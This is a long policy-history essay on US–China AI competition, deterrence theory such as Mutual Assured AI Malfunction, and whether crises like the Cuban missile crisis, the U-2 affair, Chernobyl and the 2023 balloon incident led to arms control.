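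In the example, war lowers each side's payoff by 10, so an attack would leave the leader with 40. A leader that saw no other danger in racing would accept an even freeze only if it thought an attack was more than 75% likely. If it also put the chance of an AI disaster at 25%, that threshold would fall to 50%. Deterrence and fear of the technology can therefore reinforce each other, and a threat that is too weak by itself might be enough after a warning shot makes an AI disaster seem more likely.

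*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates MAIM's prediction from its recommendation. MAIM predicts that China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence because it feared losing all its power, and that America would back down to avoid a world war. It recommends that governments encourage this stand-off, on the grounds that the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it unwise to make the threats more explicit.

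Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the American research institute RAND, argues that it isn't credible because neither country has the means to carry it out short of using nuclear weapons. Sabotage short of war is easier to threaten but achieves less. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the standard theory of preventive war doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection applies especially to cyberattacks, because if one delays the leader by a year, the laggard faces the same choice a year later against an angrier and better-defended leader.

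The threats could also start the crisis they are meant to prevent. MAIM requires each government to judge when its rival's ordinary research has become a bid for dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. He also notes that an attacker could keep sabotage or an assassination secret, which makes such attacks difficult to deter by threatening punishment. A government might attack a routine project because it overestimated its rival's progress, or conclude that an attack had already begun when its own training run failed for technical reasons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's 1995 theory to superintelligence, finds a significant risk of war before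 either country develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) is probably right that a country facing permanent inferiority would consider sabotage. It is much less clear whether the threat of sabotage would produce a stable balance, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation that would obviously be devastating, after an attack that would be hard to miss. MAIM has neither advantage, and it requires governments to act before the other side has attacked anyone.

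### How far AI would shift the balance of power

All of this assumes that a lead in AI would greatly improve a country's chances in a war. Thirty years after his original article, Fearon doubts this, at least for countries with nuclear weapons. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance.

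Fearon argues that economic size matters little once a country has a secure nuclear force. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. He accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Some of the scenarios end in war over the island.

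If Fearon is right, an attack is less likely because the expected shift in power is small and war would do enormous damage. The leader also has less to gain from racing. If racing raised its odds only from 50% to 60%, it would accept a freeze at even odds once it put the danger of disaster above about 17%. That danger remains even if he is right, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. He worries most that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a threat that gives Washington and Beijing a common interest in controls. He warns that such controls would be very hard to enforce because the same research has great civilian benefits.

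Leaders may not share Fearon's view, though. Mueller warns in his chapter that fear of a rival's disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is a fantasy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such unfounded fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also criticise Fearon for giving little weight to superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can define it properly, arguing that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

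Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race carries three risks: losing it, causing a war, and losing control of the AI. They expect a race to make war more likely. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide, and a country losing ground might let machines make nuclear decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each government could believe it would win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

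Rendall and his co-authors are more cautious about predicting a deliberate preventive attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be impossible, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be most likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

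Disbelief in what advanced AI could do therefore protects against preventive war, as they point out, but it also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. A dramatic warning shot could end both effects at once, giving leaders more reason to fear both the technology and a rival about to acquire it.

In the American literature, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race starting with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. In Root's version, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse.

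Players who will meet again often have a reason to behave well, but Fearon's gunslingers suggest why repeated rounds don't lead to cooperation here. Future cooperation is worth little to someone who may not survive the first betrayal. Root finds a possible route to cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. Even then, the two countries cooperate mainly to keep AI from spreading to others, which falls well short of freezing their own development.

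Governments could also try to reduce the damage from falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it leads in AI. In the bargaining model, this would reduce the shift in power from a rival's breakthrough and so weaken the reason to attack. Unlike a freeze, this strategy needs no agreement with Beijing, but it would not slow either country's race towards an AI that neither can control.

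## Did the Cuban missile crisis lead to arms control?

In the bargaining model, a scare leads to a freeze only if it frightens both the country that is ahead and the one that is behind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the leaders of both superpowers, and within ten months they had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. An essay in Responsible Statecraft (2022) calls the crisis the start of "the most successful effort in human history to turn back nuclear dangers". That reading now appears in arguments about AI and China, so it matters whether the crisis produced the agreements that followed.

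### The crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in western Cuba where the Soviet Union was preparing to base nuclear missiles. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Almost all his advisers recommended air strikes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on television on 22 October. He warned that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union.

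Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that if war broke out, neither of them would be able to stop it. On 28 October he agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The danger continued after that day. The command that ran America's nuclear bombers stayed at its second-highest level of alert until 21 November, while the two governments argued over Soviet bombers on the island (Norris 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*).

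The episode easily meets all three conditions in the standard definition of a crisis. It was also more dangerous than Washington knew. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, count 158 Soviet nuclear warheads already in Cuba when the blockade began, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons that Soviet troops would probably have used against an American invasion. The Americans didn't learn about the short-range weapons until a conference in 1992, so that danger can't explain what they did in 1963.

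### From the crisis to the treaty

Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote about arms control while they were still ending the crisis. Khrushchev wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his message shows that he wanted to give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and banning nuclear tests. A test ban would make new weapons harder to develop, and open-air tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world.

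On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that, with Cuba settled, the two sides could turn to nuclear testing, which he called "a far simpler question". Instruments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union had refused all inspectors since late 1961, but Khrushchev now offered two or three inspections a year.

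Khrushchev believed that he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had held two informal conversations with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, and the Soviets left thinking that Washington would accept two to four inspections. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December and released in January 1963, Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already a large reduction from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. Soviet negotiators continued to cite the lower figure for months.

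The two sides may have been closer on inspections than their public positions suggested. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy would consider six inspections a year, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. But he needed the support of his military chiefs, who argued in April 1963 that only vigorous testing could keep America ahead. Khrushchev would not go above three. He saw inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The crisis had led both men to want a deal, but two months after it their governments were disputing what two diplomats had said to each other.

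Secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the talks going. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. He and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case officials tried to block it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

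Less than ten days later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link for urgent messages between Washington and Moscow. It is the obvious precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States announced after its talks with China in September 2026.

The last round of test-ban talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, and agreed on it in only ten days. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a procedure for leaving the treaty. Moscow stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, played down the issue of nuclear proliferation when Khrushchev showed no interest in it. The three governments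 signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

### Fear, trust and learning

There is good evidence that the crisis affected both leaders. Khrushchev connected Cuba to the test ban in the same letter that renewed his offer of inspections. The *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), a New Year greeting, said that the two sides had avoided disaster by compromising and should now work to prevent new crises. Leaders have reasons to write such things whether or not they believe them, but the offer of inspections was a real concession that Khrushchev's government had refused to make for a year.

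The crisis may also have created some personal trust between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev had accepted a secret promise about the missiles in Turkey that he could hardly have enforced. By the summer of 1963 the two men had been corresponding privately for months, and each could see that the other was holding back his own generals. This trust had limits, as the dispute over Dean's conversations showed, and it depended on two leaders who were both out of power within two years.

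A third explanation is that governments learned something lasting. The political scientist Joseph Nye developed this idea in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), where a regime means a set of shared rules that restrain rivals in some part of their relationship. He found that the degree of learning differed across five parts of the nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces each side should build. This helps explain why the two governments could agree in 1963 that they needed a way to talk in an emergency without agreeing on how many missiles either should have.

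The historical record can also help separate learning from other explanations. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis, Weil (2011) compared learning with three other explanations for Khrushchev's turn from threats to arms control: the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China, and domestic politics. Weil concluded that the missile crisis was a "formative event" that made Khrushchev reconsider his beliefs. But the other factors were all at work in the same months, so a single case can't separate their effects cleanly.

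The sociologist Amitai Etzioni focused on how the two sides moved from fear to agreement. He called the events of 1963 "the Kennedy experiment" because they resembled a strategy that the psychologist Charles Osgood had published the year before. Osgood proposed that one side should take small, publicly announced steps to lower tension, invite the other to reciprocate, and take bigger steps only if it did. No step should leave the country exposed if the rival did nothing. According to an article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), events followed this pattern closely. Five days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline and the treaty followed. In later months, according to Russia Matters, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs, without negotiating them in detail.

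Kennedy wasn't carrying out Osgood's plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he hadn't heard of it at the time, and that Kennedy had no further steps in mind when he gave the speech. Etzioni found that the process stalled that autumn partly because it had succeeded in drawing offers from Moscow, which Washington had to match or be blamed for ending the thaw. West Germany also objected, and an election year was approaching. Such gestures are useful because they require little trust between the two sides. Kokotajlo's proposal, in which America would regulate its own AI companies first, has the same structure.

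### A treaty drafted before the crisis

The three governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. They also stopped testing that year, and the halt lasted almost three years without a treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had nearly agreed on banning all but small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory, and the resulting crisis wrecked the hope of signing a ban at that May's Paris summit, more than two years before the missile crisis that supposedly led to one.

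The treaty's text is even harder to credit to the crisis. The 1963 treaty was based on a draft that the Americans and British had written in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and they had first suggested a limited ban in 1959. The Soviet answer did change in 1963, but according to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring, some seven months after the crisis. If fear alone had persuaded him, he would probably have accepted it in November 1962.

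The crisis also did not resolve the dispute over inspections that had blocked the talks. The negotiators avoided it by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. In 1958 a conference of scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect even quite small tests in the atmosphere. Each government could check for itself whether the other was complying with a ban on those tests. The fear of October 1962 helped the two sides agree where cheating would be easy to detect, but it was not enough to produce agreement where one side would have had to let in the other's inspectors.

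The two militaries also gave up little under the treaty, which did very little to limit the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that testing continued underground, and in the month it was signed the Pentagon began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made nuclear development easier by making underground testing routine. The treaty was still a great success for public health, because it ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford cite a government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

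### The other lesson of Cuba

Limits on missiles came only in 1972, with the SALT I agreements, and by then the nuclear balance had changed greatly. In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind. Norris quotes a Soviet general who recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers knew American long-range nuclear forces outnumbered their own by about 17 to 1. The table combines Norris's figures for autumn 1962 with the launcher numbers that the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives as the starting point for the 1972 agreement.

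| | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles on land | 182 at the peak of the alert | About 42 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missiles on submarines | 112 | None able to reach America | 656 | 740 |

The number of Soviet warheads on long-range missiles and bombers grew about fivefold in the same ten years, from an estimated 497 to 2,550, according to *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997).

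Some Soviet officials attributed this build-up to the crisis. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior diplomat who later defected to the United States, wrote in his memoirs, published in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, that whenever anyone questioned the cost of more missiles, somebody would say, "Remember Cuba?" Kuznetsov, the deputy minister who had talked to Dean about inspections, said his country would "never tolerate such humiliation" again. Khrushchev had hoped to spend more on consumers but, according to Shevchenko, had to give that up.

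The crisis was probably not the only cause of the arms build-up that followed. Shevchenko also says that Soviet commanders had wanted to match the United States before the crisis, and had little interest in putting missiles in Cuba as a shortcut. The humiliation therefore probably helped them win an argument they were already having. The United States was already expanding its arsenal too. Its first Minuteman, a missile that crews could launch very quickly, went on alert on 27 October 1962, during the crisis, and the country had 1,000 of them by 1967. But Kristensen and Norris believe that the crisis encouraged both countries to build more of these quick-reaction weapons, which leave leaders less time to think in the next emergency.

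The Soviet Union accepted a cap on its missiles once it had caught up. A country that is behind but expects to catch up prefers not to freeze, since a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. The bargaining model leaves out this case because it assumes that the country behind expects to fall further back and so always prefers a freeze. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union kept building during the SALT talks, going from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. SALT I left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile, and by the end of the 1980s the Soviet Union had more than 11,000 long-range warheads.

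Lebow and Stein go further in *We All Lost the Cold War*, a study based on declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American policymakers. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they argue that nuclear threats provoked the Soviet Union more than they restrained it, and that America's faith in winning showdowns prolonged the Cold War. The usual American view was that such threats had restrained Moscow in 1962 and eventually helped to win the Cold War. *We all lost the Cuban missile crisis*, a later reassessment, identifies American triumphalism about the Cold War as the book's chief target and considers the book's main argument worth building on despite its limitations.

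Leaders and the public can draw opposite lessons from the same crisis. Because Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was secret, Americans outside a small circle saw a president who had stood firm and a rival who had backed down. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that they had made a trade. Later politicians who wanted a confrontation could still appeal to the public's belief that firmness alone had worked.

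### If there had been no crisis

Most of the motives for a test ban would still have existed in 1963 if Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba. People around the world were afraid of fallout, and the superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in the previous two years. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he was especially worried about China. Khrushchev was worried about West Germany. His quarrel with Beijing was also getting worse, and Harriman thought he wanted a treaty to isolate the Chinese.

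These motives made some kind of limited test ban likely during the 1960s, whatever happened in Cuba. But they don't explain the timing well, because most of them already existed in August 1962, when the Soviet Union turned down the draft that it later signed. By July 1963, the crisis had occurred, the Soviet quarrel with China had deepened, and the talks on a complete ban had failed. The crisis probably contributed by making Kennedy more willing to take a political risk with his speech and Khrushchev more willing to believe him. A fair guess is that it brought the treaty forward by a year or more, but nobody can know.

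The hotline is more clearly a result of the crisis. It was meant for the situation Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been through, bargaining by letter as their forces moved towards war. It also required no inspectors or limits on weapons. The connection to the missile limits of 1972 is weakest. The crisis may even have delayed those limits, if the humiliation of 1962 strengthened the Soviet determination to catch up.

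Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits the Partial Test Ban Treaty better than the popular story does. The crisis made leaders more interested in a solution, and officials had one ready that both sides could verify and their generals could tolerate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had by then spent five years learning what the other side would accept. Leaders had just as much fear to motivate a complete test ban, but there was no agreed method of inspection, and the opportunity passed.

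### China and the precedent

China took no part in these talks, although they were partly about China. Kennedy's officials hoped that a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to give up its nuclear programme, and they considered military action if it did not. Kennedy told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether Khrushchev might join in. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and argued that the Chinese would become more restrained once they had the bomb. Burr and Montford write that Beijing saw the Soviet role in the negotiations as directed against it. On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government publicly denounced the treaty as a fraud and called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

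A Chinese official could reasonably remember the 1963 test ban as an attempt by two stronger powers, which had finished their own tests in the atmosphere, to stop China from starting, while an American may remember it as two enemies becoming more sensible.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, explains Chinese distrust differently. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argues that China is sceptical of arms control partly because it never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a "visceral sense of responsibility" for preventing a catastrophe. He says their nuclear negotiations had produced no substantive results before the crisis, and that the hotline and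 the test ban followed within nine months.

McGuire is right about the dates, but he leaves out the years of preparation and the halt in testing from 1958 to 1961. China has also had frightening experiences. Its leaders decided to build nuclear weapons soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in the 1950s, and in 1969 its troops fought the Soviet Union, by then a nuclear superpower. If fear of nuclear war led every government to value arms control, Beijing should have come to value it too. Beijing seems to have drawn much the same lesson from the Taiwan confrontation as the Soviet generals drew from Cuba.

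McGuire also reports that leading strategists in China's armed forces describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, heard a similar view in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published on 14 May 2026, he recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

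The remark is short, anonymous and open to several interpretations. Both accounts also come from Americans who want Washington to keep up the pressure on China, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. If the speaker meant that arms control ruined the Soviet Union, the agreements of 1963 and 1972 give the claim little support. The 1963 agreement left the Soviet Union free to catch up, and the 1972 agreement left it with more missile launchers than the United States. Shevchenko's account suggests that the arms race was a heavier burden than arms control. Chinese strategists may be thinking of the larger concessions of the 1980s, which would give them a better case.

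This view would affect how Beijing responded to an AI disaster, whether or not it is historically accurate. If the US proposed joint limits in the week after an accident, Chinese officials might see an attempt to keep China in second place. McGuire expects this attitude to last as long as China believes it can catch up. He rejects waiting for an AI version of the missile crisis, since that would mean gambling on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus". He estimates that China is about eight months behind, and would rather use tighter chip controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, until China saw a deal as the best it could get.

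The Soviet case only partly supports this strategy. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 when it was far behind, but the treaty left its missile programme alone. It then spent a decade making sure it would never again have to bargain from such a position. A wide American lead in AI might likewise lead China to sign modest agreements while trying much harder to escape American pressure. McGuire would answer that chip controls can prevent China from catching up, whereas nobody could prevent the Soviet missile programme from doing so.

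The United States and China have reached one relevant agreement without a crisis. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings traces the agreement to five years of unofficial talks it held with Tsinghua University. McGuire considers it a special case, because neither military wanted to give that decision to a machine anyway. The test ban was similar, since the generals could do without the tests it prohibited.

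## What followed other spy scandals, technical surprises, accidents and military incidents?

The Cuban missile crisis was an extreme case. Nine other shocks, from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the Chinese balloon of 2023, show more broadly what can follow the kinds of events people expect from AI. For each, the useful questions are how relations had changed after one year and after five, and how much of the change would probably have happened anyway.

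### Exposed spying

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before President Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris. The Western powers had proposed the summit to discuss disarmament, Germany and East–West relations, according to the chronology in *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*. On 5 May Khrushchev called the flight an "aggressive provocation aimed at wrecking the summit conference". Washington said a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody, and Eisenhower had to admit to the spy flights. He refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation left Paris.

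The historian George Herring writes that the affair ended any chance of serious negotiations before the American election and left Berlin "more dangerous than ever" (reproduced by Dickinson College, 2020). According to the U.S. State Department, Khrushchev gave up on Eisenhower and waited for the next president. In June, Soviet negotiators abandoned the disarmament talks. But the halt in nuclear testing that had begun in 1958 lasted another 16 months, and in 1962 the two governments exchanged Powers for a Soviet spy.

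The summit might have failed even without the U-2 incident, because the two sides were far apart on Berlin. The incident more likely prevented a test ban that was nearly finished. Satellites soon replaced the U-2, and their photographs later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles, because each side could check that the other was complying. To protect these checks, each superpower had promised by 1972 not to interfere with the other's satellites.

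The balloon incident of February 2023 began in much the same way. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing when Americans saw a balloon drifting over their country. China said it was a civilian weather balloon blown off course. Blinken cancelled his trip, and an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. When he later met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, the conversation inflamed tensions, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a senior Pentagon official had described a collapse in military contacts, from the top leadership down to working groups.

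Those contacts were already weak. In 2021 the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, reportedly tried and failed three times to arrange talks with a top Chinese general, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Austin met his Chinese counterpart that November, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says* reports that the Chinese military then rebuffed American approaches over the balloon and over the interception of an American spy plane.

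Relations recovered faster than they had after 1960. Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks and begin talks on AI. The two defence ministers spoke in April 2024 (*Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, Robertson, 2024). In May 2024 officials from both governments met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI, but they reached no agreement. That November China's defence minister declined to meet his US counterpart, the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

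The balloon probably delayed the AI talks by a few months, and it should not be credited with causing them. Both governments had wanted steadier relations before it appeared, which is why Blinken had planned the trip he cancelled. The interest in AI owed more to the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The months of silence may have persuaded some officials that contact was worthwhile, but American officials had been saying so for years.

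### A rival's technical leap

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. American intelligence agencies had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The surprise forced a decision about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that American scientists had been discussing for years. That October the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy recommended against building it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

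President Truman told his officials to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, mainly because the Soviet Union might build one too. Within days British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the design of the American atomic bomb to Moscow. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was largely a copy of that design, so Fuchs's spying is perhaps the closest historical equivalent to a theft of model weights. In March Truman ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs in quantity. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some of the same physics in 1953.

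Much of this race would probably have happened without the shock. Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But nobody offered Stalin such restraint, so we can only guess how he would have responded. The 1949 test made that offer harder, because anyone in Washington who proposed waiting now had to explain why the Soviet Union would wait too.

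Sputnik also fed the arms race. After its launch in October 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles and that the United States was ahead. By then the United States had committed itself to a large missile programme, which it continued despite the new evidence.

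Yet about a year after Sputnik the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons. The satellite may have helped a little, because Eisenhower responded to the public alarm by appointing a full-time science adviser and bringing a committee of scientists into the White House. Many of them were open to a test ban, and they gave him an alternative to the advice of the weapons laboratories, which opposed one. But the main pressure for the halt was public fear of fallout, which had grown since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The superpowers would therefore quite likely have stopped testing in the late 1950s even without Sputnik, though it is hard to imagine the missile-gap scare without it.

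Both shocks gave Americans a reason to catch up or stay ahead but did not frighten the Soviet Union, which had caused them, so the bargaining model would not predict a freeze. That suggests a limit to the comparison many people drew between Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1.

### Accidents and near misses

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. In mid-May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international early-warning system for nuclear accidents. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a treaty for this purpose at a special session on 24–26 September, according to the agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

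The convention requires a government to tell others about a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. It came into force a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Diplomats could work this quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The treaty also avoided the most sensitive matter by letting governments decide whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

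Of the nine cases, the shock most clearly caused the agreement in this one. Without the explosion, the guidelines would probably have stayed voluntary for years. Chernobyl's effect on the arms race is less certain. Gorbachev later said that the accident had changed his thinking about nuclear war, and in December 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty abolishing their countries' land-based medium-range missiles. But he had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the accident.

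Historians disagree about whether Able Archer, a NATO exercise held in November 1983, was even a near miss. Headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the script, fighting began in Yemen and drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). According to the usual story, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) describes a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. An American intelligence review of 1990, secret until 2015, also concluded that the danger had been real.

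The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He found that the Warsaw Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly, and that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly set off the panic, was nowhere near operational. If he is right, the exercise was not a crisis under the standard definition, because leaders did not perceive a threat. His evidence makes a Soviet decision to strike first look unlikely, but it is harder to rule out that some Soviet commanders were seriously worried.

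A largely imaginary scare could still have affected Reagan. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody in America intended one. In January 1984 he gave a warmer speech about the Soviet Union. But his secretary of state had been urging dialogue since early 1983, a television film about nuclear war had depressed Reagan that October, and he faced an election. Less than two weeks after the exercise, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because new American missiles were arriving in Europe. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains much more of the later thaw than the scare does.

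Two months before Able Archer, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over a sensitive military area, killing 269 people. Soviet commanders seem to have thought it was a spy plane. The historian Taylor Downing, quoted in Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022), says Reagan could not believe the Soviets had mistaken the airliner's identity, and some in Washington demanded military retaliation. An error can therefore do as much damage as a deliberate attack if the victim does not accept that it was an error.

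### Collisions at sea and in the air

American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. A book by the naval historian David Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. According to Pedrozo (2012), the Walker had been trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from an American aircraft carrier, and it collided with a second Soviet ship the next day. Streifer and Sabitov (2020) note in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* that American writers misidentified the first Soviet ship for decades.

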